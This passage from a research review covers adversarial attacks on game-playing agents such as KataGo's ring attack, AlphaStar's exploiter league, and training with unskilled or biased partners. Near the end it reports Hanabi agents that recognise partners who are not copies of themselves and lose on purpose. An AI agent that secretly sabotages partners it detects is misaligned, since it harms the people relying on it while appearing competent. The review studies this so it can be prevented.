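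The robots were not especially good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose a much stronger victim: KataGo, the best publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, the number of steps it takes through the tree of possible moves before choosing one. With 4,096 visits per move, the version under attack was already much stronger than the best human players.

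Wang and colleagues gave the attacker a tree search too. Whenever the search reached a position where KataGo would move, it drew the move from KataGo's network. This required running a copy of KataGo but not access to its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so the attacker started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as it began to win.

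The first attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by exploiting a technicality in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while a few of the attacker's hopeless stones still stood in its territory, and under the computer rules those stones cancelled KataGo's points there, which put the attacker ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prohibited KataGo from passing while it could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

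The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human amateur would see the danger and capture the small group inside the ring first.

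This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search, and 95.7% when the program used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. More search helped, but it wasn't a practical solution because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

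The attacker played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. It still won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, programs it had not trained against. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games on a public server without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

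### Training KataGo against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo still played both sides, so it trained on the situations an attacker creates without facing an attacker. The original attack then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

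Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks that had received more of this training. Against the December 2023 network, one of their attackers found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Another retrained attacker used rings again. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the two-stone attacker's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of games against the updated network at 4,096 visits. Training it from an older attacker took 293 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for the network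 it beat.

The table collects their results, including those for the network that they themselves hardened in nine rounds of attack and defence. The last column compares the attacker's training with the victim's, counting the training of any earlier attacker that the attacker started from.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power, as a share of the network's |
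|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any such training | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
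| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues followed Gleave and colleagues' suggestion of more rounds in their own defence. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, and then a new attacker trained against the improved KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play.

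Every round protected KataGo against the attack it had trained on. With 256 visits, it quickly learned to win over 95% of games against that attack. It also generally kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included the old games. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, which is odd for a superhuman program facing such a weak player.

The protection did not carry over to the next attacker. All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A human who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop them all, but KataGo's network apparently had to learn each variant separately. After nine rounds it still lost 59% of games to the last attacker at 4,096 visits.

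Since that attacker came from the same series as the defence, Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. These won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. It is difficult to say how much harder, because the ninth-round attacker, which trained against KataGo at no more than 512 visits, kept winning at up to 65,536 visits.

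In the middle rounds, a failed attack did not mean that KataGo's defence worked. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against KataGo once it used 16 or more visits, but the ninth-round attacker beat those versions of KataGo too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training. Attackers often improve in jumps. The original one made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

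The attack phases used 18 times as much computing power as the defence phases, which limited how many variants KataGo could train against. A much larger and more varied collection of attacks might work better, since defending against each known attack took little computing power. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the victim keep learning while opponents look for exploits. All the attacks described here benefit from a victim that does not change after it loses.

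Researchers tested whether the type of neural network was to blame by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo uses. A ring attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Working at the same time, Wu and colleagues found that ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs, was more robust than a similar-sized convolutional network on a set of ring positions, though still vulnerable. Self-play therefore remains a likely cause, because a program that plays only itself has little reason to create positions it misjudges.

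### What the defences cost against ordinary opponents

The robot runner that trained only against the attacker lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents prevented most of this loss, but the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. The mixed training protected the runner against that one attacker, but a new attacker beat it as easily as before.

The nine-round version of KataGo also got weaker, losing 66% of games to the network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had expected some loss of strength and accepted it, since they cared more about robustness than KataGo's developers did. Some of the loss may instead be due to their training settings, which used a single set of rules and switched off several features of KataGo's normal training, such as handicap games. Training a network under the same settings with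 self-play alone would have shown how much these changes mattered.

Their preliminary tests do suggest that the games against the attacker were partly responsible. They trained the starting network on ten different mixtures of self-play and attack games. With 80% self-play or less, the network often became much worse against its earlier version. With 95% or more, it learned more slowly to resist the attack. They settled on 90% self-play data. The 18% share of attack games produced roughly that mixture, because KataGo learns only from its own moves in those games.

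KataGo's official training used attack positions in far fewer games, never more than a few tenths of a percent, and the networks continued to get stronger overall. No comparison network was trained without those positions, so it is unknown whether the networks would have improved faster without them. The rule against early passing barely weakened the program, which won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at 2,048 visits, but a hand-written rule like this covers only one known mistake.

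A minimax policy for Go would be both strong and unexploitable, so the game itself does not force an agent to give up strength for robustness. An agent that does so is limited by its network or its training.

### AlphaStar's league

KataGo's defenders waited for one attacker to finish training before responding to it. For AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the real-time war game StarCraft II, DeepMind trained attackers continuously alongside the agents they were meant to beat. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues call this arrangement a league in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

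StarCraft is prone to cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent in self-play can go round such a cycle indefinitely, forgetting how to beat a strategy as soon as its opponent abandons it. The league keeps frozen copies of past agents as opponents. It has three kinds of learning agent:

- Main agents are the ones meant for use. They play themselves in 35% of games and past members of the league in most of the others.
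- Main exploiters play the current main agents and look for their weaknesses. If they almost never win, they practise on older copies first.
- League exploiters play every past member, looking for strategies that the whole league handles badly.

Once a main exploiter beats all the main agents in over 70% of games, or reaches its time limit, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to a network that imitates human players. The exploiter then trains to find another weakness. It does not have to play well in general, and many of its strategies would lose to an opponent that expected them.

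A successful exploiter is one opponent among hundreds, so an agent that chose opponents evenly could almost ignore it. The league instead picks opponents according to how often they win. For a main agent A, the chance of meeting past player B is proportional to

(1 − P[A beats B])^p

where p is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose A beats nine past players 90% of the time and an exploiter 30% of the time. Choosing evenly, A would meet the exploiter in a tenth of its games. With p = 2, it would meet the exploiter in 84% of them. This moves training away from the best average result and towards the best worst case, at least among the opponents in the league.

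Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the exploiters contributed in a smaller setup, with one map and one of the game's three races. They measured the main agents' strength against a separate set of test opponents using Elo, the chess rating system. They also scored each league on relative population performance, where a higher score means the league is less exploitable.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
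|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

On the usual Elo scale, the gap between the top and bottom rows means the higher-rated agent would win about 84% of games. Training against exploiters came with a large gain for AlphaStar against opponents outside the league, whereas the robot runner and the nine-round KataGo had lost strength against opponents outside their training. One difference is that AlphaStar's main agents were still learning the game, and the exploiters introduced them to strategies they needed anyway. KataGo was already superhuman and had little left to learn from a weak player that relied on a single exploit.

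The population score is harder to interpret because it includes the exploiters as well as the main agents. A league with more kinds of player may score better even if none of its main agents is harder to exploit.

Training against past versions helped by itself. Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong by Elo, at 1,519, but its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with around 70% for the methods that kept old opponents in training.

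In the full league, three main agents trained for 44 days alongside nine exploiters, each with the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of the computing power went into finding weaknesses. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players on the game's public server. During training, the main agents improved against held-out opponents that followed particular human strategies, and they became harder for the main exploiters to beat.

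That last trend is encouraging, but in the Go experiments attackers sometimes struggled because their own training had stalled, not because their opponent was hard to exploit. AlphaStar played anonymously on the public server, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this did not directly measure how it would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for an exploit. KataGo had been in wide public use for about three years before anyone found the ring attack.

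### Assuming the worst without training an attacker

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduces M3DDPG, a method intended to provide the benefit of an attacker without training one. It is for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as a force or a steering angle. M3DDPG extends an earlier algorithm, MADDPG, in which each agent has two networks. The actor selects the agent's action based on that agent's own observations. The critic, used only during training, takes every agent's observations and actions as input and estimates that one agent's future reward, Q.

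M3DDPG changes the critic's calculation so that all the other agents seem to act against the one that is learning. For agent *i*, the critic learns to predict

y = r_i + γ · Q_i(x′, a′_1 + ε_1, …, a′_i, …, a′_N + ε_N)

Here r_i is the reward just received, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, x′ is the next situation, and a′_1 to a′_N are the actions that the agents' current policies would take in it. Without the ε terms, this is ordinary MADDPG. Each ε_j moves another agent's action in the direction that reduces Q_i fastest:

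ε_j = −α · ∂Q_i/∂a_j

The actor then learns to choose actions that do well even when the other agents' actions shift in this way. The other agents still follow their own policies in play, because the hostile versions of their actions are used only in the calculation. Computing them takes one extra gradient step.

An exact minimax calculation is too slow because it would search all the other agents' possible actions for the worst combination. The single step covers only small changes to those actions, and its size, α, is hard to tune. If α is too small, the method barely differs from MADDPG, but if it is too large, the critic's estimates become unreliable and the agent may fail to learn.

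Suppose an opponent is steering at 0.3 on a scale from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), and Q falls by 2 points for each unit further right. With α = 0.05, the step moves the opponent's steering to 0.4, and the agent prepares for a loss of 0.2 points. If steering hard left would lower Q by 5 points, the agent never learns this, because the slope at 0.3 moves the step right. *ROMAX* (2021) likewise argues that the step finds only a locally worst case, so the agent can still do badly against a new opponent with a very different strategy. The robot attackers and the ring attackers were both opponents of this kind, and small adjustments to normal play are unlikely to have produced them.

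Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four simulated environments that mix cooperation and competition, and report that its agents outperformed the baselines in all four. The method is still used as a defence. *SAJA* (2025), a study of attacks on multi-agent systems, adapts it to a setup where all agents share one critic, with a step size of only 0.001.

M3DDPG trains each agent as if all the others, including its teammates, were hostile. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) found the method useful in very competitive games but too pessimistic in games that were partly or fully cooperative.

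## Experiments in cooperative games: training with unskilled, noisy and biased partners

An adversarial partner can sabotage a cooperative game, so several research groups have instead used partners that play badly because they lack practice, make random errors or have unusual preferences.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021. It prepares an agent for partners with different habits and skill levels, and it uses no recordings of people.

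The method first trains a pool of partners. The researchers ran self-play 32 times, changing only the network's random starting weights. Each run lasted a billion steps and could settle on its own convention, such as walking clockwise round the ring-shaped kitchen. They kept three copies from each run: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the copy whose score was closest to half the finished agent's. This gave them 96 partners, a third of which were untrained and acted more or less at random. The weaker copies required no extra training because every run passes through those stages.

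The ego agent then trains from scratch, playing each episode with a partner drawn at random from the pool. The partners no longer learn, so a clockwise partner stays clockwise and the ego agent has to adapt to it. In self-play, both sides adjust until their habits match. The ego agent's network has a memory, so it can use the early part of an episode to work out what its partner is like.

Unlike AlphaStar's league, which favoured difficult opponents, Fictitious Co-Play draws all its partners equally often, including the useless ones.

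Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play in the five standard kitchens, using a version of the game with tomato soup. They compared it with self-play, with a population of 32 agents that learned together, and with Carroll and colleagues' method of training with a model of a person. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than each of the others, whether its partner was a human proxy, an untrained agent or one of a mixed group of self-play agents. It beat the agent trained with the human model even when the partner was the human proxy, which was much like that agent's training partner. But the agent trained with the human model may have been a fairly weak competitor, because the model had learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen.

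### How much the unskilled partners contribute

To find out which partners mattered, the researchers trained one agent with only the 32 finished partners. They also tried partners whose networks varied in width and in whether they had memory. The table shows average deliveries per episode.

| Held-out partner | Finished partners only | Finished partners, varied networks | All three stages of skill | All three stages, varied networks |
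|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Mixed self-play agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

With the human proxy, adding the unskilled copies raised the score by 5.9 deliveries, while varying the networks raised it by 2.3. Once the pool contained unskilled copies, varying the networks did not raise the score further.

More self-play runs, and so more conventions, helped up to a point. With all three stages in the pool, the agent made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy when the pool came from 4 runs, 10.6 with 32 runs and 10.8 with 128. Even the smallest of these pools, with 12 partners, produced a better agent than 32 finished partners with varied networks did. Most of the gain therefore came from unskilled partners, and a smaller part from variety among the runs.

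The experiment removed the untrained and half-trained copies together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The ego agent probably learns different things from each. With an untrained partner, it has to do nearly all the cooking while avoiding a partner that moves at random. With a half-trained partner, which does some of the work, it has to notice what still needs doing. Both partners also leave the kitchen in states that two experts would never produce, and Gessler and colleagues found that practice in unfamiliar states helps even without unfamiliar partners.

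The results show only indirectly how the agents did with good partners, because the mixed group contained equal numbers of untrained, half-trained and finished agents. If its untrained members resembled the separate untrained group, the other two thirds averaged about 12.5 deliveries with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and just under 10 with the agent trained only on finished partners. Practice with bad partners apparently improved results with more capable strangers too. The Fictitious Co-Play agent could still have done slightly worse with finished agents if it did much better with half-trained ones.

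### The trial with people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents from the different training methods and earned 10 cents per soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any of the three competitors or with the agent that had never trained with unskilled partners (p < .001 for each comparison).

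After every two games, participants said on a five-point scale which of the two partners they preferred. They favoured the Fictitious Co-Play agent over the self-play agent (p < .001), the jointly trained population (p = .011) and the human-trained agent (p = .047), although the last result is only just significant. In two of the kitchens, they sometimes preferred another agent.

The recordings suggest why training with unskilled partners helped. People stood still for much of the game, as weak self-play agents often do but fully trained ones rarely do. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, a sign that it got stuck behind people less often. It also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

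These participants earned money for every soup, so they had a reason to cooperate. The trial therefore measures how well the agent does with people of varying skill who want the team to succeed. It does not show how the agent would do with people like those who got in the agent's way in Carroll and colleagues' study.

### Partners with hidden preferences

A half-trained cook is on the way to becoming a good one, so it has the same goal as its finished version. Saving more copies of it would never produce a skilled cook who refuses to touch onions. Yu and colleagues, whose 2023 paper *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* supplied the earlier example of a person who avoids onions, construct such partners by giving them a different reward:

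r_w(s, a) = w_1 · φ_1(s, a) + … + w_m · φ_m(s, a)

Each φ records an event, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each w is that event's weight in the partner's reward. The ego agent never observes these weights. A large negative weight on picking up onions produces a partner that avoids them.

To build the pool, the researchers draw a set of weights and train a partner to maximise r_w alongside a teammate that maximises the ordinary score. They repeat this with many sets of weights and keep partners that differ widely in how often they cause each event. The ego agent trains with this pool but earns the game's ordinary reward, so it has to score well despite its partner's preferences.

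Yu and colleagues report that the resulting agent earned more than agents from earlier methods when it played with learned human models, scripted partners and real people. The people also rated it the most helpful. The method can directly produce only those preferences that can be expressed as weights on the listed events. For example, if no event on the list covers which way a cook walks round the kitchen, no choice of weights will directly produce a partner that insists on walking clockwise.

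In *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) studied a helper whose reward depends on its partner's preferences. The helper and its partner, called the user, move around a grid of 25 cells with two kinds of fruit. Each user values each kind between −1 and 1, so some users want to avoid fruit that others collect. The helper earns reward according to the user's values but is penalized for getting close to the user. It observes the rewards during training but only the user's actions after deployment.

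The helper estimates the user's values by finding the values that best explain the user's movements. In one version, it then picks a precomputed best response to the most similar user from training. In another, a single neural network takes the estimate as an extra input.

The researchers tested both adaptive versions with 441 different users and compared them with two fixed policies, one that minimised worst-case regret across users and one that did best on average. Under both fixed policies, the helper stayed away from the user and from both kinds of fruit, so it gave no help even to users who wanted everything collected. This is similar to the caution of an agent that always hunts hare in the stag hunt. Both adaptive versions had much lower worst-case regret than the fixed policies.

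Ghosh and colleagues also derived a limit on what a wrong estimate can cost. If the estimate of the user's values is off by at most ε, the helper's total reward falls short of the best possible by no more than

ε · α · r_max / (1 − γ) + I · √(2βε) · r_max / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward in one step, and γ again discounts later rewards. The constants α and β measure how fast the rewards and the user's behaviour change as the user's values change. The quantity I, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next. A mistaken estimate therefore does little harm if users with similar values act alike, or if the user has little influence on events.

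In practice the limit is very loose. The total reward can never exceed r_max / (1 − γ), and with the experiment's γ of 0.99, the second term alone is larger than that unless I · √(2βε) is below 0.01. The experimental setup also favored the adaptive helper, because its estimate could improve over 1,000 episodes with the same user, and because the users ignored it and so never changed their habits in response.

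### What average reward misses

All these studies evaluate an agent mainly by its reward with a set of test partners. Knott and colleagues wrote their unit tests for Overcooked because they doubted that this reward would reveal failures in rare situations. They then used the tests to compare ways of choosing training partners.

The partners were either imitation models trained on recordings of people or hand-written planners with adjustable faults. The planners could pause at random, take a roundabout path, refuse to step aside in a narrow passage or plan without regard to the other cook. The researchers trained agents with a single partner or with 20, and measured the agents' average reward with a separate set of ten imitation models and ten planners.

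Average reward and test scores often led to different conclusions. Varied starting states generally raised test scores with every kind of training partner, but they lowered average reward only when the partners were planners. An agent trained with one planner had nearly the same average reward as an agent trained with one imitation model, but it handled unusual kitchen states better.

A mixed pool of ten imitation models and ten planners had the opposite effect. Compared with a pool of 20 imitation models, it raised average reward considerably but left the test scores about the same. The whole gain came from one kitchen with a narrow corridor. The mixed pool also had an advantage because it contained both kinds of partner the researchers used to measure average reward.

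Average reward was therefore not a reliable measure of robustness, because it partly reflected how closely the test partners resembled the training partners. The unit tests do not measure how often each situation would arise, so an agent that fails 40% of them might fail very rarely in ordinary use.

Training with 20 imitation models instead of one improved both measures, but using 20 planners instead of one typically made no difference or made the agent worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planners differed too much for the agent to learn to deal with them all, and that a larger network or longer training might help. But increasing the number of planners, up to 500, slowly improved every measure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the planners were simply too varied.

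Training with a more robust partner also did not make agents more robust. Planners fitted to human play passed 81% of the tests on unusual states, compared with 21% for imitation models. Yet agents trained with planners tended to do worse overall than those trained with imitation models.

### Rewarding an agent for reacting

Another approach keeps the usual training partners but changes what the agent earns. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, add a reward for being responsive to the partner. They call the quantity transfer empowerment, and for a partner *k* and an agent *j* they define it as

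E(s) = max_ω I(a_k at time t ; a_j at time t + 1 | s)

The mutual information I measures how much one learns about the agent's next action from the partner's current action. If five different messages from the partner reliably led to five different actions, the value would be log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If the agent always did the same thing, it would be zero.

The maximum is taken over hypothetical partner policies ω, so the measure depends on how the agent would react if its partner behaved differently. The method is somewhat like training with a perturbed partner, but the unusual actions occur only in the calculation of the extra reward, and the real partner can keep playing as usual. The measure does not distinguish useful reactions from useless ones, so the agent has to learn the difference from the ordinary task reward.

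The researchers tested the idea on three tasks in which a speaker knows the target and a listener has to reach it. They added the reward to MADDPG, which M3DDPG also extends, and averaged the learning curves over three runs. The table shows the listener's average distance from the target, so lower figures are better.

| Task | Plain MADDPG | With the reward for reacting |
|---|---|---|
| Three coloured landmarks, one message for each | 0.221 | 0.414 |
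| Six landmarks without colours, five messages | 0.440 | 0.460 |
| The same, with obstacles and landmarks the listener can't see | 0.520 | 0.440 |

In the hardest task, the rate of obstacle collisions also fell from 60% to 27%. With the reward for reacting, each message there moved the listener in a distinct direction, and one worked as a stop signal. But in the easiest task, the listener's average distance nearly doubled. A fixed code was enough for that task, and the extra reward seems to have interfered with learning it.

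That loss occurred with the agent's own competent training partner. Van der Heiden and colleagues did not aim to improve play with unfamiliar partners and tested each agent only with the partner it had trained with, so it is unknown whether the training helped with unfamiliar ones.

### More randomness in self-play

In *Entropy Is All You Need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, Forkel and Foerster (2025) likewise changed the training objective instead of the partners. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Self-play agents tend to develop private codes for their hints, which a partner from another training run can't interpret.

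Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a small bonus for randomness, so that the agent doesn't settle too early on one way of playing. The agent then maximises

reward + β · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ_a π(a | s) · ln π(a | s)

The entropy H is highest when all actions are equally likely. Forkel and Foerster raised the entropy weight β from the usual 0.01 to 0.05 in a standard algorithm. Agents from separate training runs then worked together better than agents from any earlier method, including methods designed for that purpose. Other settings also mattered, and networks with memory did much better in cross-play than networks without it.

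In self-play, the bonus makes both agents more erratic, so each in effect trains with a noisy partner that is otherwise as good as itself. For a single decision, the policy that maximises this objective is the quantal response described earlier, with λ = 1/β. Raising β fivefold divides λ by five, and both players make more mistakes.

This can make separate runs reach the same equilibrium. In the stag hunt, they must do so once λ falls below about 3.6, but unfortunately both players mostly hunt hare in that equilibrium.

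The two cooks who must walk round the ring in the same direction do no better. If x is the probability that each walks clockwise, an equilibrium satisfies x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2x − 1))). For λ below 2, the only solution is x = 1/2. In every run, each cook then chooses either direction with equal probability, and the cooks collide half the time. So more randomness can remove private conventions, but it helps only if a good way of playing remains without them. Forkel and Foerster also describe simple games in which extra randomness does not lead to perfect cross-play.

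In Hanabi, the agents played with competent partners they had not trained with. The result is good evidence that noise in training need not harm play with rational partners, and can improve it, but it doesn't show how the agents would do with a partner that plays badly.

### Removing random players from training

In *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) regard random players as a hindrance and discard the agent's experience with them. They use competitive games, namely football, small StarCraft battles and a chase in which the ego agent is the prey and scores when exactly one of three predators touches it. They define an irrational strategy narrowly, as one that picks every action with equal probability regardless of observations.

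Before the main training, they train a filter to recognise such opponents. In the chase, they train it on games against 20 teams of predators, ten of them random. A randomly moving prey plays many short games against each team, and at each step the filter receives what the prey can observe and the prey's last five actions. The filter combines its scores from ten games before it classifies a team. In the main training, episodes against teams that the filter has labelled random do not change the prey's policy or its opponent model, which is the part of the network that predicts what the predators will do. They do not use the filter after training.

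The researchers made 20% to 50% of the training opponents random and compared SLICR with LIAM, an earlier method that also models opponents. SLICR achieved up to 300 more single-predator contacts than LIAM. But in the main comparison, without added random opponents, it also led by up to 400 against familiar teams and 200 against unfamiliar ones. SLICR also differs from LIAM in its reward and opponent model, so its lead is not evidence that the filter helped.

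Random opponents could still plausibly do more harm here than in the kitchen, because SLICR relies heavily on predicting its opponents in some games. In the basic football task, it scored 47 goals in 100 episodes against familiar teams when its policy used the opponent model and 12 when it did not, although the version with the model was also nearly twice as large. In the StarCraft battles, the two versions did about equally well. When an opponent chooses every move at random, its moves can't be predicted, so those episodes add noise to the model's training.

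Rafieioskouei and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the Fictitious Co-Play study partly because the researchers had different aims. The share of random players does not explain the disagreement, since a third of the partners in Fictitious Co-Play's pool are untrained, which is within the range of 20% to 50% that Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested. But Strouse and colleagues wanted an agent that could work with incompetent partners, and their agent's score with untrained partners rose from 1.0 to 8.6 deliveries when its training included unskilled ones. An agent trained with SLICR's filter gets no practice against random opponents, which is reasonable only if it is unlikely to meet them or if playing badly against them would matter little.

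The ego agent can also learn useful skills from training with a random cook. In most of the kitchens, one cook can make soup alone, so the agent earns reward by doing the whole job and avoiding collisions. These skills also help with human partners, who often stand still. In the chase, by contrast, a random predator gives the prey little practice at handling deliberate pursuit.

Forkel and Foerster's result is compatible with SLICR. Their agents became more random but still chose good moves more often than bad ones, and each could learn from the other's actions. SLICR's filter targets only opponents whose actions carry no information about the game, so a skilled player who makes a mistake one time in ten would not meet its definition of irrational.

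Researchers disagree about whether random partners slow down learning. Knott and colleagues doubted that a pool of random agents would prepare an agent for people unless the pool was extremely large, yet Strouse and colleagues succeeded with 32 untrained partners alongside 64 trained ones. Strouse's agent had a larger network and trained for a billion steps, which may have let it learn about random partners without neglecting the others. Applying SLICR's filter to a Fictitious Co-Play pool would help settle whether the untrained or the half-trained partners produced the gain, because it would remove the untrained ones and leave the half-trained ones.

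## When an adversarial partner sabotages the shared task

An attacker in Go can hurt its victim only by winning, and KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with the right moves. In a common-payoff game, an attacker can sabotage the task for both players, so the victim has no better reply to learn.

### A spoiling move

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, illustrate the problem with a game that lasts one move. The victim picks A or B, the adversary picks C, D or E, and both receive the same reward:

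| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Ordinary adversarial training, which Gleave and colleagues used on the robot runner, rewards the adversary for lowering the victim's reward, so the adversary plays E. If the victim plays A with probability x, it earns on average x against C, 1 − x against D and −1 against E. Since x doesn't affect the result against E, the victim can't raise its reward by changing its policy, and training stops improving the policy.

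E is never a best response, because either C or D always earns at least 1/2. C is best when x is 1/2 or more, and D is best when x is 1/2 or less. If the adversary may only play a best response to some policy the victim could have, it can choose C or D but not E, and the victim's worst case is the smaller of x and 1 − x. This is highest at x = 1/2, so the victim learns to play A and B with equal probability, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 with any rational partner.

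The robust victim gives up some reward for its guarantee, as did the cook who tossed a coin to choose a direction round the ring. With a partner that plays C, the victim earns half of what it would by always playing A.

Rewarding the adversary for the victim's regret would also rule out E, but this can fail in longer games. Regret compares the victim with a second agent that plays well with the same adversary. If the adversary can tell the two agents apart, it can cooperate with the second agent and sabotage the victim.

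### Hanabi agents that throw the game

Researchers ran into sabotage while trying to produce varied training partners. In adversarial diversity, a new partner σ learns to score well with copies of itself and badly with an existing agent μ. It maximises

V(σ, σ) − λ · V(σ, μ)

where λ sets how much incompatibility counts. A low score between the two should mean that they follow different conventions, like a clockwise and an anticlockwise cook. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) similarly trains partners to be incompatible with the ego agent while scoring well in self-play. The self-play term is there to keep the partners competent, and it does exclude a partner that sabotages every game.

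An agent can cooperate well with copies of itself and still sabotage strangers, as Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. In Hanabi, the team loses a life whenever someone plays a card that doesn't fit, and losing all three lives ends the game with a score of zero out of 25. The researchers trained new agents that played a quarter of their games with an existing agent, and reversed the reward in those games. The new agents scored almost 24 with copies of themselves and practically zero with the existing agent.

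To find out why, Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card despite knowing from the hints it had received that the card could not fit. They repeated the experiment with four existing agents and compared the simple method with their own, ADVERSITY.

| Existing agent | Score with it, simple method | Score with it, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, simple method | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
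|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers hints about rank | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Prefers hints about colour | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Imitates human players | 0.0 | 7.5 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| Avoids private codes | 0.0 | 9.1 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

The agents trained with the simple method also averaged 1.57 sabotages per game with the three agents they had not trained against. They had evidently learned to recognise when their partner was not a copy of themselves, and then to lose on purpose. The lower count in the colour row is misleading because that agent often played cards without any hint, which is bad play but doesn't meet the strict definition of sabotage.

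ADVERSITY removes the information an agent would need to decide when to sabotage. At each turn, the training program generates a possible deal of the hidden cards that fits what the agent has seen. With probability λ, it treats all the earlier moves as the existing agent's, has that agent make the next one, and reverses the reward. Otherwise, it treats the agent as playing with a copy of itself. The same observations can lead to either case, so the agent cannot use them to tell which partner it has.

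The resulting agents made about as many hopeless plays as a well-behaved agent does with a copy of itself (0.06 per game) and still scored about 24 in self-play. Their low scores with the existing agents seem to come from real differences in convention. For example, agents trained to differ from the one that prefers rank hints consistently used colour hints to point out playable cards.

The method relies on hidden cards, players taking turns and everyone seeing each move. Cui and colleagues say its main limitation is how much computing power it needs.

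### Handshakes in the kitchen

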